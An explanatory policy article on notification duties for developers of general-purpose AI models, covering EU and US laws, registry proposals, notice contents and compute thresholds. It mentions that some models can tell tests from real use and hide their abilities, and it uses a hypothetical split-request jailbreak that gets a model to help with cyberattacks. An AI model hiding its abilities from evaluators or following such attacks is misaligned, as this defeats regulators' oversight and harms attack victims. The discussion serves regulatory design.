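# Notification Regimes for Releasing General-Purpose AI Models and What Regulators Can Learn from Them

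## What is a notification regime for AI models?

A notification regime for AI models is a set of laws requiring the developer of a general-purpose AI model to give a public authority specified facts about the model by a specified time, often before release. "Developer" here means the organisation that trains a model and makes it available; the term in EU law is "provider". The developer does not need the authority's approval and may go on training or selling the model once it has sent the notice. The European Union's law took effect in August 2025, and several American states have since passed related ones. Similar duties have applied for much longer to makers of drugs and chemicals and to companies that plan to merge. The basic argument for extending these duties to AI is that officials cannot oversee a model they do not know about.

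### The models and how developers make them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks rather than one specialised function. One such model may draft letters, write software and operate a computer. Its developer can also sell access to other companies, which build the model into their own products. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, similarly defines a general-purpose model as one that is competent at a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can integrate into many different products.

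Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, uses a rule of thumb. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, is more than 10^23 and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only play chess or only transcribe speech doesn't count, even at ten times that compute, while a model below the threshold does count if it can handle a wide range of tasks well. American laws tend to regulate a narrower group, "frontier" models, the general-purpose models at or near the state of the art.

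A developer makes decisions about a new model for months before the public hears of it, and some of the earliest are about hardware. A leading training run occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so the company has to set aside that computing power in advance. In *Recital 112*, one of the AI Act's explanatory paragraphs, the EU's legislators reasoned that a developer can therefore know before training ends whether its model will cross a legal threshold.

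Staff also collect and clean the training data, removing duplicates and sometimes dangerous material. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and acquires its broad abilities. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on selected examples, rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, and alternates this with tests until the results are good enough. Engineers then combine the model with other components, such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a product built around several models.

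The developer then releases the model, which means making it available to outsiders through a product, an interface that other companies' software can call, or a download of the model's weights (the numbers that training has adjusted). The choice of method matters to an authority because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Developers keep fine-tuning the model after release, and the Commission treats everything a developer does to a model from the start of the large pre-training run onwards as part of the life of that one model.

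A developer may also use a model within its own organisation, either before releasing it or without releasing it at all. This is called internal deployment, and it can be extensive. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that AI had generated about 90% of the company's internal code.

### What developers know and authorities do not

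At each of these stages, the developer learns things that outsiders do not, such as what data went into the model, what safety problems came up and how the model performed on internal tests. Outsiders can hardly find these things out by building a copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

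Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold information about their models, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping the models secure. But withholding it can also hide bad practice, such as training on data the company had no licence to use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the most influential developers as "extremely opaque on critical topics".

Release narrows the gap somewhat, because users complain, researchers probe the model, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. Internal deployment produces none of these signals, as Kwon and Casper point out, even though the internal version of a model often runs with fewer safeguards and with access to company code that no customer would get. A regulator has no independent way to establish which internal models exist, let alone what they can do. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments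 could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes an extreme case in which a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. That scenario is hypothetical, but a more ordinary problem already exists. The best models improve from month to month while major legislation takes years, so officials who depend on what companies volunteer will often be writing rules for outdated models.

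A notice can include only what the developer knows about the model, and that knowledge is limited too. Pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave once it is in use, and some models can now distinguish a test from real use.

### How notification differs from its neighbours

A notification can involve little, as it does in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must inform the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the criterion for the most heavily regulated class, or of learning that the model will meet it. The notice mainly contains an estimate of training compute and how the developer arrived at it. The procedure doesn't require the developer to wait for a reply.

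Public disclosure has a different audience from notification. The EU also requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, and California has a law on the same subject. The main advantage of publishing is that anyone can check the summary. But rivals and criminals can read it too, so developers will resist including commercially sensitive or hazardous information, which a confidential notice can contain.

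Some laws instead let an authority demand documents. Under the AI Act, developers must keep technical documentation up to date and hand it over on request, according to European Commission guidance. This power is of little use to an authority that does not know whom to ask. Kwon and Casper find this weakness in a proposed American federal law, which would let regulators request code, data and even model weights, but only from companies they had already identified.

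A registry is a lasting record of models or developers that an authority compiles from notifications. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that every national government set one up for the most capable models. Developers would have to register a model before its public release and then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The entry would include the model's size, training compute, training data, security measures and test results. New York's law, by contrast, requires developers to register, which identifies the companies but not the models they run internally.

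In pre-release testing, a public body examines the model itself, using access that the developer provides, rather than relying on the developer's word. The body usually cannot block a dangerous release. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) looked at the European Union and nineteen countries without a leading developer of their own, and found that almost none of the evaluation bodies there had the power to act on their findings.

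Incident reports come later. They tell an authority that a model has caused serious harm, or nearly did.

Under licensing, by contrast, the developer may not release a model until the authority approves it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and influential proposal, distinguished between a licence to deploy a model widely and a licence to develop one. The argument for the stricter development licence is that someone could steal or leak a model before the developer deploys it. The proposal reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches appear inadequate. McKernon and colleagues left licensing out of their registry, arguing that it works in mature industries, where regulators know which precautions to require, and that AI safety testing had not reached that point. There are more tests now than in 2024, but they still predict behaviour in use poorly, so much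 of the objection still holds.

| Rule | Who receives the information | When | Can the authority stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Everyone | Usually at release | No |
| Notification | An authority | By a set moment, often before release | Not by means of the notice |
| Registration | An authority, which keeps a lasting record | Before release or by a fixed date, then at each update | Only if the law bars unregistered models |
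| Pre-release testing | A public body, through its own examination | Before release | Only if a separate law says so |
| Incident report | An authority | After serious harm or a near miss | No; the model is usually in use already |
| Licensing | The authority that decides | Before release, or before training | Yes |

An authority that cannot refuse a notice may still have other powers over the model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model for evaluation, require a developer to reduce risks, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Commission learns from a notice where it might need these powers.

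### One model under each rule

Suppose a large company called Lanner plans a general-purpose model called Plover. In January it estimates the training compute at 2 × 10^26 FLOP and books the chips. Pre-training will run from March to June and post-training until August. From July, Lanner's engineers will use an early version to write code. The company wants to release Plover in October.

Under a notification rule like the EU's, Lanner's first paperwork is due in January. The company sends its compute estimate and the method behind it within two weeks, and starts training in March whether or not an official has read the notice. If the law tied the notice to release instead, the authority might not hear of Plover until the autumn, after Lanner's engineers had been working with the model for months.

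A registry like the one McKernon and colleagues propose would require more information, but later. Lanner would have until October to file its entry and would then revisit it every six months. Under a public disclosure rule, the company would post a summary of its training data when it released the model, and rivals could read it as easily as officials.

Pre-release testing would take up part of August and September. Lanner gives a public institute access to the nearly finished model, and the testers discover that Plover will help with a cyberattack if they break the request into small, innocent-looking steps. Lanner would probably try to fix this, but other law determines whether it has to and whether it must delay the October release.

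Suppose the fix is incomplete, and in December a criminal uses Plover to cripple a hospital's computers. If the harm meets the statutory definition, Lanner must report the incident to the authorities within 15 days under California's law and within 72 hours under New York's. Under a licensing rule, Lanner might instead have had to apply for permission in the summer and hold Plover back until the authority decided. If the rule required a licence for development, Lanner would have had to leave its chips idle in March until it received the permit.

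A legislature can adopt more than one of these rules. In the EU, Lanner would have to provide the public summary, the notification and the incident report for the same model. If Lanner released an improved Plover the following spring, built on the same pre-training run, the Commission would regard it as a later version of the same model.

### Where such duties exist, and what is in doubt

The EU has the most explicit notification duty for general-purpose models. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. California's law has applied since January 2026, Illinois's starts in 2027, and developers have until 1 January 2027 to register in New York, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). China announced a national registry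 of algorithms in 2021 and later extended its rules to generative AI. Binding duties are rare elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the relevant provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied were in binding law, and that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

Whether these duties are worth having depends on what happens after the notice arrives. Do the notices build regulatory capacity, meaning better knowledge, staff and tools, or does the authority only store them? Do regulators or lawmakers use them, for example to monitor models already on the market or write later rules? And how should lawmakers design the duty: which models should it cover, when should notice be due, and what facts should the notice include?

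*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which regulating too early may entrench ineffective policies but waiting too long may leave the public exposed. The law therefore relies on companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and it gives public bodies a role in checking the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues think the state still has to strengthen its ability to check them.

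## How could being notified make a regulator more capable?

To check a developer's claims about a model, a regulator first has to know that the model exists. It also needs staff who understand the claims, its own tests, a contact at the company, and the legal power to require answers. Together these make up its regulatory capacity. A notice directly supplies some of them but does almost nothing for the others, so its value depends heavily on what else the government funds and legislates.

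### What a notice supplies by itself

The most direct gain is that officials know in advance that a model exists, who its developer is, and roughly how large it is. A notice also identifies someone at the company whom officials can call with questions. According to Recital 112 of the AI Act, in the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the EU's notification duty is meant partly to help the Commission's AI Office anticipate the most heavily regulated models and to let developers start engaging with the Office early.

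Notification affects a regulator's legal powers indirectly. A regulator can't use a power to demand information from a company until it knows that the law covers that company, and Kwon and Casper note that it can't yet demand the facts that would settle this. A notice supplies some of those facts. A legislature still has to grant the power to demand the rest, and *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested that enforcement might also need powers to investigate on site and to require audits.

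Regulators need money for skilled staff and testing tools, and notifications don't provide it. McKernon and colleagues argue that a registry builds expertise, because the government has to assemble a team to run it and the team learns by interpreting what developers submit. That plausibly explains how staff improve once hired, but the government has to hire them first. According to *AI Regulation*, a Stanford law paper on the practical obstacles to AI rules, fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into public service in 2022. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a finding of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise" in the United States and links it to uncompetitive pay. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026), a study of supervised trials of new AI systems, found that national authorities in the EU have limited or no technical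 expertise in assessing AI, depending on the country.

### From a filed notice to a better test

Lanner, the hypothetical company from the previous section, can illustrate how a notice might improve oversight. Suppose the law requires a fuller notice than the EU's, so Lanner reports Plover's planned training compute in January and its test results in September.

If officials learn in January that a very large model will be ready by late summer, they can reserve testers' time for August and September, even though they can't yet say whether the model is dangerous.

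In September, the regulator has to interpret Lanner's report that Plover refuses nearly every request for help with a cyberattack. An official without a technical background would probably take this as good news, but a security specialist would ask whether Lanner's testers had tried breaking a request into small, innocent-looking steps, and Lanner would have to admit that they hadn't.

The specialist then looks at notices from two other developers. Both tried the split requests and found their safeguards much weaker against them. A single company can't easily make this comparison because it doesn't see its rivals' confidential results. The authority now knows that the weakness is common and that Lanner's omission is unusual.

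Finally, the authority writes its own split-request test, runs it on all three models, and moves cybersecurity ahead of some less urgent work. It also adds a question about split requests to the form's next version, which should make the next year's notices more informative.

The process can fail at any step. Without a skilled reader, the authority never asks the question. If the three developers describe their tests in incompatible terms, nobody can compare the tests. If the authority has no access to the models, it cannot run the new test. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) call the abilities governments need here a new "muscle" and expect building it to take significant time and talent.

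### How the idea developed in 2023 and 2024

Several groups proposed duties of this kind within about eighteen months. The launch of ChatGPT had caught governments unprepared, and companies were becoming more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition and safety in declining to publish the compute and design details that developers had previously disclosed with large models.

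*Frontier AI Regulation* argued that regulators who don't understand a technology may regulate the wrong companies, or choose remedies that fail or backfire. It listed four ways to give them "visibility": voluntary disclosure, compulsory reporting, audits, and legal protection for whistleblowers. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so some of the early support for reporting came from people at companies that would have to report.

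Mulani and Whittlestone set out a more practical plan in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, published in 2023 by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. ("Foundation model" was then the usual term for what EU law calls a general-purpose model.) They proposed a voluntary pilot in which leading developers would send "training run reports" to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a unit of the British government. Developers would send a first version before training, ideally at least a month ahead, and fuller versions during training, before release and after release. A policy manager and two subject experts would analyse the reports and advise the rest of government. Standards bodies could use the advice to set technical benchmarks, regulators to write guidance, and security advisers to plan for emergencies.

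Mulani and Whittlestone gave three reasons why the British government still needed written reports, even though leading developers had just promised it early access to their models. The reports would include results of tests that the government could not yet run itself. They would also include facts, such as training compute, that nobody can discover by using a model. And they would arrive before there was a finished model to examine.

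*Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed requiring developers to notify the government when they began large training runs, as an early warning of new capabilities. The institute accepted that Britain might begin with voluntary or contractual arrangements. The proposal was part of one of eighteen recommendations. Others called for more money for regulators, a common set of legal powers, and pilot projects to build expertise inside government, which was relying largely on industry for its understanding of the field. Three months later, the institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) asked EU negotiators for a similar duty that included reporting compute figures and test results, and suggested that large developers pay a fee to fund the AI Office.

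In 2024, Kolt and colleagues proposed sharing reports with other developers and independent experts as well. McKernon and colleagues then proposed a lasting registry in place of occasional reports. They expected it to help governments monitor the technology, find the models to which a rule applied, write new rules and develop expertise. They relied more on customers than on inspectors to enforce registration. Businesses would have to check that any model they used was registered if it met the criteria for registration, and developers who failed to register would lose sales as well as face fines.

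The idea has since become a fairly standard part of larger plans. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, combines notice before the largest training runs with duties to report security measures, large data centres and the results of safety tests. These proposals had hardly any evidence from a working AI notification regime to draw on. They are arguments about what ought to happen, supported by analogies with other industries.

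### What a notice should contain

McKernon and colleagues recommend leaving out any item that an authority can't clearly link to one of its goals. This is a sensible test, because each additional item takes the developer time to prepare and increases the amount of information that could be stolen. The proposals differ in detail, but five items pass fairly easily.

| Item | What the developer reports | Decision it informs |
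|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations planned or used, including post-training, and the method of estimation | Whether stricter duties apply; when to schedule testers |
| Evaluations | Tests, methods and results, including successful attempts to defeat the safeguards | Which dangers the authority should examine first |
| Intended uses | Main purposes, and other significant uses found in testing | Which other regulators to alert |
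| Safeguards | Protection against misuse and theft, and monitoring after release | Whether to question the developer or seek improvements |
| Release plan | Date, method, and whether outsiders can download the weights | How quickly to act, and how much certainty to require beforehand |

Compute is the easiest of these to report, since developers have to budget for it anyway. McKernon and colleagues would require the reported figure to be within 10% of an independent assessment. Compute trends across many notices can help an authority estimate how soon it will face more capable models. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and the amount needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling as methods improve.

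A regulator can learn more about a model's dangers from test results, provided that the notice explains how the developer obtained them. Mulani and Whittlestone would ask for a full account of the tests, including who took part and what precautions they took. McKernon and colleagues would have developers share the tests they had already done but would not prescribe any. But under this approach, a company that had done little testing would have little to report. The regulator would at least notice the gap and could assign its own testers to fill it.

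Intended use is an awkward question to ask about a general-purpose model. A few plain sentences, plus any important uses that came up in testing, are probably enough. If Lanner expected hospitals to use Plover for diagnosis, the authority could alert the medical regulator before the hospitals started buying it.

A description of safeguards is more useful if it includes failures. Kolt and colleagues would ask developers to report when their internal procedures didn't work or staff didn't follow them. The release plan determines how much time a regulator has to deal with a problem. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so officials need to raise any doubts about an open release before the planned date.

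The proposals disagree about which hardware details developers should report. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted to know the type, number and location of chips. McKernon and colleagues advised against collecting locations, because a leaked list could help saboteurs or spies and officials would have little immediate use for the information. They would ask only for total computing capacity, the numbers and types of chips, and the name of any cloud provider. Their view seems better for a notice about a model, because none of the decisions in the table requires the address of a data centre. An authority responsible for detecting secret training runs might reasonably want it.

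They also left out the sources and copyright status of training data, at least initially, because they expected developers to resist so strongly that the dispute would delay the registry. Developers would report only the amount and type of data, choosing the type from a list that included categories such as biological data. The omission is a political compromise more than a judgement about what is useful, and a copyright regulator would probably reject it.

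### Who receives it, who else may see it, and when it changes

Mulani and Whittlestone wanted developers to report to a single body, partly so that they wouldn't have to answer the same question several times. Kolt and colleagues thought some material, such as evidence that a model could help someone make a pathogen, might be better sent to specialist agencies. These views are compatible if one office receives every notice and passes on the parts other agencies need. The EU also has a strong practical reason to use a central recipient, because some national authorities have little technical expertise.

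The office should probably be part of government. McKernon and colleagues warn that if a government outsources its registry, the contractor will gain the experience of running it, which is one of the reasons for the government to have a registry. They want the people who monitor AI to work closely with the people who write the rules.

The office also has to keep the notices secure, since one might describe an attack that defeats a model's safeguards. *Frontier AI Regulation* recommends collecting only what is clearly necessary, limiting how long the authority keeps it, and restricting access to a few staff. Mulani and Whittlestone would add a protocol, agreed with the developers, specifying who may use each piece of information and for what. These precautions reduce the risk of a breach but can't remove it. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach of the US government's personnel office,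 which affected 22.1 million records.

Complete secrecy would have drawbacks too, because outside experts and other developers could not learn from the reports. Kolt and colleagues would therefore show different parts of a report to different readers. Only government would see how a developer built its model. Independent experts would also see information about risks and safeguards, as would other developers if they contributed reports of their own. The authority could remove a company's name before sharing a report, although readers might sometimes guess it from the tests. McKernon and colleagues would keep nearly everything confidential at first, while letting the public check whether a particular model was registered.

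A notice also goes out of date. McKernon and colleagues chose updates every six months because they thought quarterly reports would burden developers for little benefit and annual ones would be out of date by the end of the year. Closely related models could share an entry, but developers would have to make a complete new submission for any version that exceeded the most capable earlier one by about 20% in size, compute, training data or certain dangerous capabilities. But six months is a long time in this field. Also requiring developers to report important changes promptly, such as a newly discovered dangerous ability or a decision to release the weights, would solve most of this problem without adding routine paperwork.

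### Unread filings

The simplest objection is that nobody will do anything with the notices. Experience with other kinds of disclosure gives this some support. *AI Regulation* cites research on mandatory financial reporting that found the benefits were concentrated in places that strengthened enforcement at the same time. It also cites a study of hedge funds in which disclosure helped even without enforcement by a regulator, apparently because the investors reading it were sophisticated. A confidential notice goes only to officials, so nobody else can act on it if they ignore it.

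Supporters reply that there would be few notices to read. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, which is why Mulani and Whittlestone thought three people could run their pilot. But suppose ten developers each train two qualifying models a year and report on each model four times. Two experts would then receive 80 technical reports a year, about one every three working days. Since they would also have to question the developers and brief other departments, they could read every report but investigate very little.

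The Ada Lovelace Institute had a much larger organisation in mind. It compared the EU's future AI regulator with Britain's civil aviation authority, which had more than 1,000 staff, and its nuclear regulator, which had around 700. The institute's proposed fee would help pay for an expansion and has a precedent in the European Medicines Agency, which gets about 80% of its funding from the companies it regulates. The objection can therefore be met with more funding, rather than a better-designed form. A legislature that won't provide the money should ask for shorter notices about fewer models.

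Even well-paid officials may not understand everything developers report. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that disclosure can overcome secrecy but not the growing gap between what AI systems can do and what their overseers can judge. Regulators now rely mostly on expertise that lets them talk credibly with developers without building systems themselves, and the paper predicts that this will become inadequate as systems become more opaque. If a model can hide its abilities during a test, an honest developer may send a mistaken report and a competent official may believe it. Notification cannot solve this problem, but it can show the authority which tests developers are relying on, and therefore where better methods are most urgently needed.

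### Selective disclosure

Developers might also leave out bad results. Kolt and colleagues and Mulani and Whittlestone both warn of a subtler problem, that developers might avoid looking for them. If a company has to report every alarming test result, and the report could later be used against it in court, its lawyers may prefer that its engineers not run the test.

Kolt and colleagues propose some legal protection for companies that take part in reporting, along with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting and independent auditors to help detect it. These measures can conflict, because broad immunity would encourage candour but could also excuse a company that knowingly released a dangerous model, as long as it had filed a report. A narrower rule seems preferable. The law could limit the use of an honest report as evidence in a lawsuit but keep the company liable for what it does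 after learning of the danger. The authority also needs to require some tests or run them itself, so that companies can't deliberately remain ignorant of dangers.

An authority could examine only a few notices in depth each year, chosen partly at random so that no developer could predict which of its claims officials would test. Without such checks, regulators may have to rely on companies to report accurately. *AI Regulation* recounts that American regulators gave up random sampling of food labels, and that government auditors concluded in 1994 that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would largely depend on the food industry. Disclosure duties did lead hedge funds to change their internal governance in ways that made their reports more accurate. A reporting duty may therefore improve a company's own record-keeping, but officials should still check its reports.

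### Dependence on developers' own categories

An accurate notice can still mislead if the developer decides what the words mean. This happened after a 2020 order required US federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. According to *AI Regulation*, at most half of the agencies with demonstrable AI uses published an inventory, and Customs and Border Protection refused to classify its facial scanning as AI.

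For general-purpose models, the problem often concerns how developers score tests. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, cites OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This choice is cautious because it risks overstating the danger rather than missing it. But another developer could count refusals as failures and report a much lower score for an equally capable model. An official comparing the two scores would conclude that the second model was safer.

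Martino Lena proposes that the regulator maintain a public list of the points in a model's development at which such judgements arise. Developers could still make their own choices, but they would have to record each one and the principles behind it under the regulator's headings. The AI Office could then see which companies were consistent outliers and ask them why. This would make the refusal problem visible, but it wouldn't make the two scores comparable. To compare them, the regulator would have to prescribe a scoring rule or ask for the number of refusals separately. Asking for separate numbers is probably better for now, because officials could recalculate the results without forcing every developer to use the same test.

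*From Principles to Rules* (2024) similarly argues that reporting requirements should be quite specific, and considers regulators and standards bodies capable of writing them. They will still need developers' help, at least at first. *Law Proofing the Future* points out that the expertise a company offers comes mixed with its interests, which can bias the regulator's decisions. Regular contact with developers, one of the benefits of notification, can therefore also make a regulator more dependent on them. Inviting independent experts to comment on the form is a simple precaution. Mulani and Whittlestone, like Kolt and colleagues, give outside experts an advisory role.

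### Signs that capacity has grown

The number of notices received shows that developers are complying, but it shows little about whether the authority is learning from them. Kolt and colleagues list four qualities that a government recipient needs: information security, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. They don't propose ways to measure these qualities, but each should leave evidence that an auditor or a parliamentary committee could look for.

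As the authority becomes more competent, it should ask better questions. Its staff should find more errors and omissions in notices over time, and developers should correct them. The authority's own tests should sometimes contradict a developer's results, and it should be able to explain the difference. Every six months, it could also write down what it expects the next models to be able to do, then check those forecasts after release. If the forecasts have not improved after three years of notices, the officials have probably not learned much about where the technology is going.

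An auditor could assess the authority's ability to respond by asking for examples of what it did differently because of something in a notice, such as creating a test, dropping a project, or warning another agency. To assess independence, the auditor could check whether the authority ever presses a large developer on a point the developer would rather avoid, and how often staff leave to work for the companies they oversee. Evidence about security is harder to interpret, because the absence of known leaks may only mean that nobody has detected one. Simulated break-ins by outside specialists would be more informative.

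Even a clear improvement might have a cause other than notification, such as a larger budget or better public documentation from developers. To help separate these causes, the authority could record whether staff could have reached each useful finding from material published at the time. If Lanner's website had already described Plover's weakness to split requests, a good reader could have found it without a notice. If officials noticed the weakness only by comparing three confidential filings, notification deserves some of the credit.

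## Which models, and which moment, should trigger a notice?

A duty to notify must specify which models it covers and when the notice is due, and each choice limits the other. Before training, a developer knows how much compute it has booked but not what the model will be able to do. After release, an authority can learn about a model's abilities, customers and income, but by then it has lost the time to prepare. Training compute is therefore the most practical basis for an early notice. But it misses several important kinds of model, and a law that relies on compute alone will leave the authority poorly informed about them.

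### Compute, capability, revenue and users

The EU presumes that a model belongs to its most heavily regulated class, "systemic-risk" models, if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) compares this with a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, whose reporting threshold was ten times higher, at 10^26. At the time, the EU's threshold covered GPT-4 and possibly Google's Gemini. A compute threshold is easy to apply and can be used before the model exists. But it covers some large models that turn out to be unremarkable and misses small ones that turn out to be dangerous.

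Capability is closer to what lawmakers care about, and EU law defines systemic-risk models by it. To qualify, a model must have abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and crossing the compute threshold only creates a presumption that it does. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer can contest the presumption with benchmark results, or with forecasts if the model isn't finished. The developer can't argue that its safeguards remove the danger, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage a systemic risk rather than as evidence that there isn't one. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

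The drawbacks of a capability trigger are that test results come late and depend on which tests the developer chose to run. The EU's standard also rises as the best models improve, even though a model that can help cripple a hospital is no less dangerous because a newer one does it better. The American order instead referred to high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A fixed standard like this makes more sense for safety, but officials and developers would need to agree on a test for each task.

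A revenue threshold is based on a company's size rather than how powerful its models are. California, for example, imposes its heavier duties only on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This spares small companies the paperwork, and officials can check revenue against company accounts. But a well-funded start-up can train a leading model before it sells anything, and a developer that gives away its model weights may earn little from them.

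The number of users measures how many people a faulty model could affect. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists this number among the grounds for designation and presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A notification trigger based on user numbers comes too late to be much help, and it misses dangerous models with few users. It is also hard to apply to downloadable models, because no one can reliably count the users of downloaded weights.

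### Estimating training compute

For large language models, a simple formula gives a reasonable estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers the model uses to process each piece of text), and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 is roughly how many operations training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

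Suppose that Lanner, the hypothetical company from earlier sections, plans a smaller model than Plover, called Dunlin. It will have 400 billion parameters, all active, and Lanner will train it on 15 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Dunlin is therefore well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well below 10^26.

Lanner can check the estimate against its hardware. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it would multiply the number of chips by the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed, and the average share of that speed the chips achieve. If Lanner uses 20,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of it, the cluster performs 8 × 10^18 operations per second. The run will take 4.5 million seconds, or about 52 days, and will pass 10^25 FLOP after about 14.5 days.

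The guidelines allow an error of 30% in either direction, so Dunlin's true figure could be anywhere from about 2.5 × 10^25 to 4.7 × 10^25. That whole range is over the threshold, but a developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 might be over it too. Since a slightly lower estimate would save a developer from having to notify, officials should look hardest at the assumptions behind estimates just below the threshold, but developers don't have to send them those estimates.

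The estimate also depends on which parameters the developer counts. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which process each token with only part of the network. The guidelines give a version of the formula that uses total parameters, but only for dense models, in which every parameter is active. Applying it to a mixture with 2 trillion parameters, of which 400 billion are active at a time, would give 1.8 × 10^26 with Dunlin's training data. That is five times too high and would wrongly put the model above a 10^26 threshold.

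The formula covers a single training run, whereas the EU's threshold applies to cumulative compute. Developers have to add the compute they use for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data (training material produced by a model). If they generate 100 samples and keep the best 10, they must count the compute for all 100. They can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of separate models that score the main model's answers, so the figure omits some of the work that makes a model more capable.

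### What an authority would learn, and when

Suppose Lanner estimates Dunlin's training compute in January and starts training on 1 March. The run passes 10^25 FLOP on 15 March and ends on 22 April. Lanner then does post-training and safety tests, lets its engineers use Dunlin from June, releases it in September, and upgrades it the following February. The date and content of the notice would depend on which of these events triggered it.

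| Trigger | When the authority hears | What it learns | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated compute above 10^25 FLOP | January | Developer, planned size and rough schedule | Abilities, safeguards, and whether training will succeed |
| Compute used passes 10^25 FLOP | Mid-March | That the run is under way | Abilities and safeguards |
| A test finds a specified dangerous ability | May | What Dunlin can do and how Lanner tested it | How well safeguards work in practice |
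| Start of internal deployment | June | Which staff use Dunlin, for what, and with what access | How outsiders will use it |
| One month before release | August | Near-final test results, safeguards and release plan | Harm in actual use |
| 10,000 business users | Perhaps November | Dunlin's reach | Time to prepare |
| Major change | February | New abilities and changed safeguards | Effects of the upgrade in use |
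| Developer's revenue passes a limit | When Lanner closes its accounts | That Lanner is a large company | Anything about Dunlin |

If the authority used a compute threshold of 10^26 and no other trigger, it would never receive a notice about Dunlin.

A notice before training gives officials the most time, which is why several 2023 proposals called for one. It's also the least informative, and some of the models described will never exist because companies cancel runs or change their plans. This is tolerable if developers only have to file a short notice. The EU's two-week rule takes roughly this approach, because the Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main run.

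There is little reason to wait until the run passes the threshold. Nothing special happens to Dunlin when it does so on 15 March, and Lanner knew in January that it would. But a rule based only on estimates would miss a developer that guessed too low or trained a model for longer than planned. The European Commission therefore expects developers with estimates below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life, and to notify if the total exceeds the threshold or is going to.

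A notice before internal deployment would fill the gap between January and August. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Companies also use their best models to help build the next ones. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and developers can use that ability without releasing the model.

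It is hard to define when internal deployment starts. An engineer who tries out a half-trained model for an afternoon hasn't deployed it in any useful sense. A workable rule might require notice when a model begins doing regular work for staff other than its testers, or when it gets permission to change the company's code or use outside networks. The second condition matters because even a test can give a model enough access to do damage.

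A notice given shortly before release can include almost everything an authority wants to know, but it leaves little time to use the information. In one month, officials could question Lanner about its results but probably couldn't design a new test. The authority should have longer for a model with downloadable weights.

The EU's threshold trigger does little after a model is released. An upgrade counts as the same model, so a model already over the threshold doesn't trigger a new notice, however much its abilities improve. The exception is when a developer has persuaded the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk. That developer must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. A general duty to report major changes would be more useful, and the registry proposal by McKernon and colleagues shows one way to define them, with its 20% rule for new versions.

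The best combination is probably a short notice before training, a fuller one before internal deployment or release (whichever comes first), and an update after any major change. The authority would learn something from each that it couldn't have learned from the one before.

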